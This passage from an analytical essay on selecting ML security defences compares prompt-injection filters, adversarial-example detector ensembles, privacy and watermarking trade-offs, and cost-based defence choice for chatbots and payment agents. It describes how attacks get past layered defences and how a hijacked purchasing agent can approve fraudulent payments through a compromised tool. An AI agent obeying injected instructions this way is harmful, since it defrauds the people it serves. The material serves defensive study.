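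Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the small gain from the second input defence to a weakness it shares with the first, since both rely on the model obeying an added instruction. They also point out that the ten-attempt attacker beat the self-reminder on 73% of the harmful tasks where it beat spotlighting. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attacker beat the self-reminder on 60.3% of all tasks, so we would expect an overlap of about 60% even if the failures were independent.

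The layered defence had the lowest attack success on both models but refused the most harmless requests, so it is not a strict improvement on either of its input defences. Its lead over the self-reminder on Llama was also small enough to be due to chance. Most of the wrongful refusals came from the input layer. The output check caused only 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama, so using that check alone might be a better trade-off.

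An earlier version applied its defences only when a classifier flagged a request as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Screening saves computation and spares harmless users from the defences, but the later layers can't stop an attack that the classifier has cleared.

### Attacks that beat every layer at once

The case against relying on independent failures is older than language-model filters. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations of defences for image classifiers. One consisted of three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, and it rejected an image if any detector flagged it. He and colleagues attacked it in two steps:

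1. They treated the classifier and detectors as a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", which it returned whenever any detector objected.
2. They ran an ordinary attack on that classifier, looking for a small change that produced a wrong answer other than "adversarial".

The attack worked on every image tested. On CIFAR-10, the three detectors raised the average ℓ2 change the attacker needed by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but the change was still too small to see.

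Attacks designed for one detector often also beat the others. Examples designed to fool one of the detectors fooled the other two 92% and 51% of the time, but those designed for the weakest detector fooled the others only about 20% of the time. An attacker who targets a strong detector may therefore get past a weak one without extra effort.

He et al. also tested feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's answers on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Its designers expected the two alterations to complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, an attack needed a 23% larger change to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it needed a smaller change to beat the combination (0.60) than to beat colour reduction alone (0.95).

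*ATHENA* (2020) argues that such combinations need many more defences. Each of its weak defences is a classifier trained on images altered in a particular way, and the system combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. The paper found that two or three alterations rarely work against every attacker, but that the defences could complement each other as their number and variety grew.

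Combining networks in an ensemble could plausibly help if they have different weaknesses, but networks designed to differ have often shared weaknesses. The 2020 study of thirteen published defences included three ensembles. One trained its members to disagree about the wrong answers, and its reported accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for longer and used varied methods. Another trained each member on a different task, and its accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. The third used networks with different numerical precision and was left with 1.5% accuracy. Choosing one member at random instead of taking a vote also helps only if the members have different weaknesses.

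### When a defence weakens its partner

Combining defences that alter training or inputs can work less well than using one of them alone. *ME-Net* (2019) describes a preprocessing defence that deletes random pixels, estimates the missing values and passes the reconstructed image to a classifier. The paper states that preprocessing can make adversarial training less effective, but reports that ME-Net consistently improved on adversarial training.

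The original type of attack left the combination of ME-Net and adversarial training with about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2020 study then averaged the attack's gradient over 40 random choices of deleted pixels, and accuracy fell to 32%. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% on the same network design. The combination probably did worse because its developers trained it against the weaker attack, so the network didn't learn to resist the stronger one. ME-Net without adversarial training kept 15%, so the same component can help an ordinary network and harm an adversarially trained one.

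The damage can be much worse. A network that keeps only the largest values in each layer had a reported robust accuracy of 50% when combined with adversarial training, but a better attack reduced this to 0.16%. The added component had removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally provides.

### Protections with different aims

Developers may also want to keep their training data private or prove that somebody has stolen their model. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained over 1,000 models to see whether methods for proving ownership work alongside adversarial training and differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the model by capping the example's effect on each update and adding noise.

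The tests covered three ways of proving ownership. In watermarking, the owner trains the model to give chosen answers to 100 unusual images, which can later be used to test a suspected copy. In the radioactive data method, the owner puts invisible marks in some training images to help recognise models trained on them. Dataset inference looks for signs that a suspected copy learned from the owner's training data.

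Three of the six pairs conflicted:

- **Watermarks and differential privacy.** The share of watermark images with the chosen answer fell from 97% to 36% on MNIST. The model has to memorise those unusual images, which differential privacy is designed to prevent.
- **Radioactive data and adversarial training.** On CIFAR-10, the signal that identifies marked data fell from 0.202 to 0.003. The marks resemble adversarial changes, which adversarial training teaches the model to ignore.
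- **Watermarks and adversarial training.** The watermark survived, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 65%.

The last result is the least certain. An accuracy of 82% at an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 is far above RobustBench's best score in 2021 at the easier limit of 8/255, so the attack was probably weak. The other two conflicts don't depend on how strong an attack is.

Weakening one protection to help the other did not produce a good compromise. Szyller and Asokan then applied differential privacy to the main training data but not to the watermark images. This restored the MNIST watermark to 97%, though they question whether the privacy guarantee still holds for the model as a whole. Dataset inference conflicted with neither of the defences it was paired with, but it sometimes led to false accusations against people who had independently trained a model on similar data.

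In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) try to predict how a defence against one risk affects other risks. They conjecture that the main causes of these side effects are overfitting, which is doing better on training data than on new data, and memorising individual examples. For instance, adversarial training widens the difference between how a model responds to its training examples and how it responds to other inputs, which helps an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

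One framework lists factors that each defence changes and each attack exploits. A single defence can change several factors that have opposite effects on the same attack. For example, adversarial training moves most training examples further from the boundary between classes, which makes one privacy attack harder, but its other effects can make that attack easier. Predicting the result therefore requires judging which factor matters more. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing these interactions, notes that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors is still missing.

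### Privacy against robustness

Memorisation does not seem to explain one important side effect. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied model inversion, in which an attacker with full access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct the faces it learned from. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person. These are their results for one network design on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs:

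| Privacy defence | Ordinary accuracy | Leakage | Accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

Torp and colleagues tested 18 models, some with these defences and some without, and could predict leakage from ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy at three sizes of change. The R² was 0.93 to 0.95, and ordinary accuracy contributed little to the prediction. But all three sizes were smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. At the usual limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was about zero with or without a privacy defence. The relation is therefore better evidence about what the models had learned than about a loss of practical protection.

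Torp and colleagues propose that the privacy defences make models rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that help identify a person but that humans cannot see and that are easy to alter. A model that relies on them reveals less about what a face looks like, but small changes to an image fool it more easily.

To test this, they reversed the usual aim of adversarial training. They slightly altered a photograph of one person until the model identified it as another, then trained the model to give that second name. They trained five of ten models this way, chosen at random. Leakage was 6.5% in those models and 84% in the other five. This is strong evidence that the training reduces leakage. It also supports the proposed cause, although the training could have changed other things too.

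Two other experiments count against memorisation. The attacker recovered no recognisable faces from models that had memorised randomly assigned names. When the researchers deleted almost 98% of the pixels before training, leakage was still 59%, compared with 63% for a model of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs.

Some privacy defences seemed to avoid the trade-off by disrupting the gradients that the attacker follows. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked these defences again with a different objective and larger steps. Leakage from one of them, NegLS, rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. They then fitted the trade-off to the original defences and used it to predict leakage from others. Adapting the attacks raised the pseudo-R² of these predictions from 0.60 to 0.66. Judging the reconstructions with an adversarially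 trained classifier as well raised it to 0.74.

The choice of judge reversed which model appeared to leak more. With the original attack and the standard judge, leakage was 43.0% for an adversarially trained model and 82.3% for an undefended one. With an adversarially trained judge, the same reconstructions gave 90.1% for the adversarially trained model and 46.3% for the undefended one. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as the truth, so part of the improved fit may come from the adversarially trained judge recognising the kind of features robust models use. They leave open whether a practical defence could prevent reconstruction without losing robustness.

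## Choosing a defence for a particular system

Even if no defence or combination of defences is best everywhere, people still have to choose one to install. Computer scientists have long faced a similar choice between ordinary algorithms. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975; journal version 1976) gave that choice a general form. Smith-Miles (2008), in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*, states Rice's problem as a question: "Which algorithm is likely to perform best for my problem?"

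### Matching the method to the case

Rice's model has four parts: the cases that may come up, the features of each case that are observable beforehand, the available methods, and a measure of performance. Let f(x) be the features of case x, and p(a, x) the performance of method a on that case. The task is to find a rule S that maps features to a method and makes p(S(f(x)), x) as high as possible.

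Sorting is a simple example. Insertion sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists but very slow on long, shuffled ones, where merge sort does better. A program can quickly check a list's length and use it to choose between the two.

| Part of the model | Sorting a list | Defending a system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Lists | Systems, with their users and likely attackers |
| Features | Length, how nearly sorted the list is | What attackers can change, what the system can do, how common attacks are, which model it runs |
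| Methods | Insertion sort, merge sort | Defences, combinations of them, or no defence |
| Performance | Running time | Total cost of successful attacks, wrong refusals, delay and computation |

*Automated algorithm selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2019) reports that for practically any intensively studied computational problem, different algorithms do best on different cases. This observation is about real problems, so unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, it doesn't depend on averaging over every conceivable problem.

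How well a selection rule works depends on the features it uses. The model is clearly one that matters, since the same safety instruction made a DeepSeek model answer fewer unsafe requests and a Llama model answer more. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues sort defences by two other features, the type of attack and the stage of a model's life at which the defence applies. A developer worried about poisoned training data, for example, can look up the preparation stage and find the suggestion to collect data from different sources at different times. Brink and colleagues did not test the defences, so their classification narrows the list of candidates but doesn't rank them.

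Choosing a defence is harder than choosing a sorting algorithm because attackers change their methods when they learn which defence they face, whereas a list stays the same whichever algorithm is chosen. It is also harder to tell how well a defence works. Anyone can time a sorting program, but a successful attack may go unnoticed for months and make a poor defence look good.

### From a threat model to a choice

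A developer can make the selection systematic in six steps:

1. Write down the threat model, including how many attempts an attacker gets.
2. List the candidate defences and discard those that another candidate dominates.
3. Test the rest with attacks adapted to each one.
4. Put a price on each kind of error.
5. Choose the option with the lowest expected cost, counting "no defence" and "don't deploy the system" as options.
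6. Decide in advance which events will trigger a new test, such as a model update, a newly connected tool or a newly published attack.

For the second step, Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting defences on a graph with one axis for each thing the developer cares about, such as accuracy and robustness. The defences that no other defence dominates form the Pareto front, and the developer chooses from these. Published scores can put the wrong defences on this front, because a defence tested only against weak attacks may appear to dominate a better one tested against strong attacks. It is therefore safer to discard a defence only if its rival did better against attacks that were at least as strong. A dominated defence may also be worth keeping as an extra layer if it catches attacks that the others miss.

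The third step should use the system as it will be deployed. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, found that common robustness measures are poor indicators of how models perform against real attackers. Meyers also reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that storing a model's numbers at lower precision introduces new weaknesses. A developer who plans to compress a model can't assume either result will apply, and should test the compressed version.

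Retesting matters most for defences that learn from known attacks. Brink and colleagues say that developers should ideally repeat adversarial training periodically, adding attacks discovered since the last round.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 100 are attacks. Defence A stops 95% of attacks and rejects 2% of harmless requests. Defence B stops 80% of attacks and rejects 0.1% of harmless requests, so neither defence is better on both measures.

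A lets 5 attacks succeed and wrongly refuses about 20,000 harmless requests. B lets 20 attacks succeed and wrongly refuses about 1,000. A therefore stops 15 more attacks than B but wrongly refuses about 19,000 more requests, so it is the better choice only if one successful attack does more harm than about 1,270 wrong refusals.

The same comparison works for any two defences. Let L be the cost of a successful attack, c the cost of a wrong refusal, and p the share of requests that are attacks. Let s be the share of attacks that a defence stops, and r the share of harmless requests that it rejects. If A stops more attacks than B, it has the lower expected cost when

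L/c > ((1 − p)/p) × (r_A − r_B)/(s_A − s_B)

The defender should also consider using neither defence. B stops 80 attacks but causes 1,000 wrong refusals, or 12.5 for each attack stopped. So if a successful attack does less harm than 12.5 wrong refusals, using neither is best. If it does as much harm as 12.5 to 1,270 wrong refusals, B is best, and above that A is.

The following example uses invented costs for two services with this traffic. The first is a customer-service chatbot. When it wrongly refuses a customer, a member of staff takes over, which costs £4. A successful attack makes the chatbot say something offensive or promise a discount that doesn't exist, and costs £500 on average. The second service is an agent that makes payments. A wrong refusal also costs £4, because an employee has to make the payment by hand, but a successful attack costs £10,000.

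| | Successful attacks | Wrong refusals | Monthly cost, chatbot | Monthly cost, payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | £50,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Defence A | 5 | 19,998 | £82,500 | £130,000 |
| Defence B | 20 | 1,000 | £14,000 | £204,000 |

The chatbot should use B and the payment agent should use A. For the chatbot, A is worse than no defence, because its wrong refusals cost £80,000 and it prevents only £47,500 of harm. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would have picked A for both.

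### When the attack rate changes

A defence is worthwhile if preventing one successful attack is worth more than a certain number of wrong refusals. The table lists this break-even number for each defence. It depends heavily on how common attacks are.

| Attacks per million requests | B beats no defence above | A beats B above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 12,670 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 1,270 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 127 |
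| 10,000 | 0.12 | 12.5 |

For the payment agent, a successful attack is as bad as 2,500 wrong refusals, so A is the better choice only above about 51 attacks per million requests. For the chatbot, a successful attack is only as bad as 125 wrong refusals, and that threshold rises to about 1,000 attacks per million.

Real attack rates are hard to find. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 prompt injections, or about 13 per million. This figure counts pages on the open web, not requests to a particular service. At that rate, even the payment agent should use B, but it may face a higher one, because a thief would plant instructions where a payment agent is likely to read them. Some of the injections in the survey had other purposes, such as identifying bots or protecting a site's content.

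The paper's own study of the code-hosting site GitHub gives a reason to take wrong refusals seriously. The study found that most hidden text addressed to AI there came from projects directing their own agents, so a filter that rejected all such text would mainly block instructions from legitimate sources.

The choice of defence can also change the attack rate. If the payment agent faces 40 attacks a month with either defence, B costs £84,000 and A costs £100,000. But if thieves learn that B is easier to beat and double their attacks, B's cost rises to £164,000 and A becomes the better choice. A defender who expects attackers to respond this way should use a separate attack rate for each defence.

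### When the attack figures are uncertain

The share of harmless requests that a defence rejects is fairly easy to measure. If A rejects 2% of 50,000 harmless requests from the service's records, the true rate is probably within about 0.1 percentage points of that. The share of attacks it stops is much less certain. If A stops 95 of 100 test attacks, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

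Adaptive attackers are a larger source of error. Nasr and colleagues beat defences that had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, so the 95% for A may be far too high.

At 100 attacks a month, A is the better choice for the payment agent only if it stops at least 87.6% of attacks, assuming B really stops 80%. Suppose the developer thinks A is equally likely to stop 95% or 75% of adaptive attacks. The average is 85%, which gives A an expected cost of £230,000, compared with £204,000 for B. Without more information, the developer should use B.

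A test that showed whether A stops 95% or 75% of attacks would let the developer use A in the first case and B in the second. The expected cost would then fall to £167,000, so the test is worth up to £37,000 for each month that its result stays valid, even though it doesn't improve either defence. The developer can use this figure to decide how much to spend on adaptive testing. For the chatbot, the test is worth nothing, because B is cheaper than A even if A stops every attack.

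Expected cost is a poor guide when a single attack could ruin the company. If each successful attack has a 1% chance of ruining it, the risk of ruin in a month is about 5% with A and 18% with B. No sensible company would accept either risk. David C makes the same point about prompt injection: if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, it may not be a good use for a language model.

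### Limiting what an attack can do

The calculation so far holds the damage from an attack fixed, but the developer can often reduce it. David C argues that if a model's output controls a tool, the developer should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to that tool. The most important safeguards are therefore ordinary program rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs.

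Suppose the payment agent can't lose more than £1,000 to any one attacker without a person's approval, and the approver always notices fraud. B's monthly cost then falls from £204,000 to £24,000, compared with £130,000 for A without a limit. The £106,000 difference would pay for about 26,500 approvals a month at £4 each. The limit has to cover the total an attacker can obtain, because attackers could get around a limit on single payments by making more of them. The assumption about approvers is optimistic, since people who approve hundreds of payments a day will miss some fraud.

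The developer could also apply the strict defence, A, only to requests that could do harm. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests involve a payment, that all 100 attacks are among them, and that the other requests can do no harm. Applying A only to the payment requests causes about 400 wrong refusals instead of 20,000. A is now the better choice if a successful attack does more harm than about 25 wrong refusals, down from 1,270.

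This applies Rice's idea to each request instead of to the whole service. It works only if the attacker can't control the feature that determines which defence applies. Sending rotated pictures to a rotation specialist was weak because the attacker could control the rotation. The payment agent should therefore apply A whenever it is about to make a payment, rather than when the request sounds as if it concerns money.

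### What official guidance recommends

Governments have published a good deal of advice, but none of it identifies a best defence. In the current edition of their taxonomy, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations may have to accept trade-offs and set priorities according to the system and its use. They deliberately do not address how organisations should make these decisions in light of the evidence on attacks and defences.

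Its practical recommendations still fit the six steps well. Developers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves, and should measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together. People who build applications can assume that injection will sometimes succeed, and give models that read untrusted material fewer permissions than other models. Vassilev and colleagues accept that testing can't prove a model safe, but argue that it can make attacks require more skill or patience than many attackers have.

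David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that developers should instead reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. It advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. It also recommends recording failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and those early failures may reveal them.

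The most cautious advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It recommends giving agents few permissions at first, adding more in stages, and withdrawing them if continuous testing finds failures. High-stakes actions should require approval from a person as well as agreement between several agents.

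A fully independent payment agent would go against this advice, whichever filter it used. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A filter that checked only what customers typed would not detect this attack, so a threat model for the agent has to include its tools as well as its users.

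The agencies also recommend considering alternatives to an agent, such as abolishing a low-value process. These alternatives belong in the cost calculation too. If an ordinary program can make the same payments for less than the £130,000 a month that errors cost with defence A, the company may not need an agent.

The guidance is less helpful to a company that can't afford everything in it. The agencies list dozens of controls, including filters, monitoring, isolation and human approval, and recommend several overlapping layers. They don't say which controls to adopt first or how many harmless requests each one will block. NIST was still drafting more specific documents in January 2026, when it held a workshop on a cybersecurity profile for AI and reported on its work on security controls for AI systems.

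Deep and colleagues recommend restricting AI systems that handle sensitive operations to trusted staff until a tool like their own company's has verified the defences. Restricting access is sensible because it removes many attackers from the threat model, but their company would profit from the advice to use such a tool.

### What organisations do in practice

Studies of practitioners suggest that few have followed a procedure like this one. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, of which 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. In interviews for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) found that developers often confused attacks on machine learning with other security threats.

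They also found that developers thought about the security of whole workflows, while most academic research concerned single models. The developers were probably closer to the truth, because the damage from a planted instruction depends on what the agent can do next, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations' use of defences depended on whether they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This roughly matches the cost calculation, in which a higher attack rate justifies more defence. But some companies may have waited for an attack before adopting defences, and others may have noticed attacks only because their existing defences detected them.

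All three studies predate the widespread use of language-model agents, so they are weak evidence about what companies do now. Brink and colleagues counted 24 papers on defences published in 2014 and 5,415 in 2023, yet they found little public knowledge of which attacks people actually carry out. A developer can choose from thousands of proposed defences but may have to guess the attack rate, and a different rate can lead to a completely different choice.

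### When "it depends" becomes an excuse

A critic could reasonably object that choosing case by case makes bad choices too easy to excuse, because the right choice always depends on the circumstances. A supplier whose product fails a test can say that the test used the wrong threat model. A company that wants a cheap defence can assume that attacks are rare and harmless.

The best protection against this is to write down the threat model and the acceptable side effects before testing. The claim that a filter "protects against prompt injection" is too vague to check. A tester could disprove a supplier's claim that at most 10% of attackers who know the filter and get 100 attempts each will obtain a payment, and that the filter will reject at most 0.5% of the previous month's harmless requests. If the supplier responds to a failure by reducing the number of attempts to ten, customers can see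 that the claim has changed.

A written threat model can still be too narrow. The purchasing agent's developers might list every attack a customer could attempt but overlook attacks that come through the agent's tools. Writing the list down gives an outsider a chance to notice the omission. Although the best defence may depend on the attack rate and the costs, a dominated defence can be ruled out because the one that dominates it is the better choice whatever their values.

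An auditor can check the cost assumptions in the same way. If a company faces 100 attacks per million requests and chooses B for its payment agent, that choice makes sense only if a successful attack costs less than about 1,270 wrong refusals. At £4 per refusal, that is just over £5,000, which the auditor can compare with the payments the agent is allowed to make.
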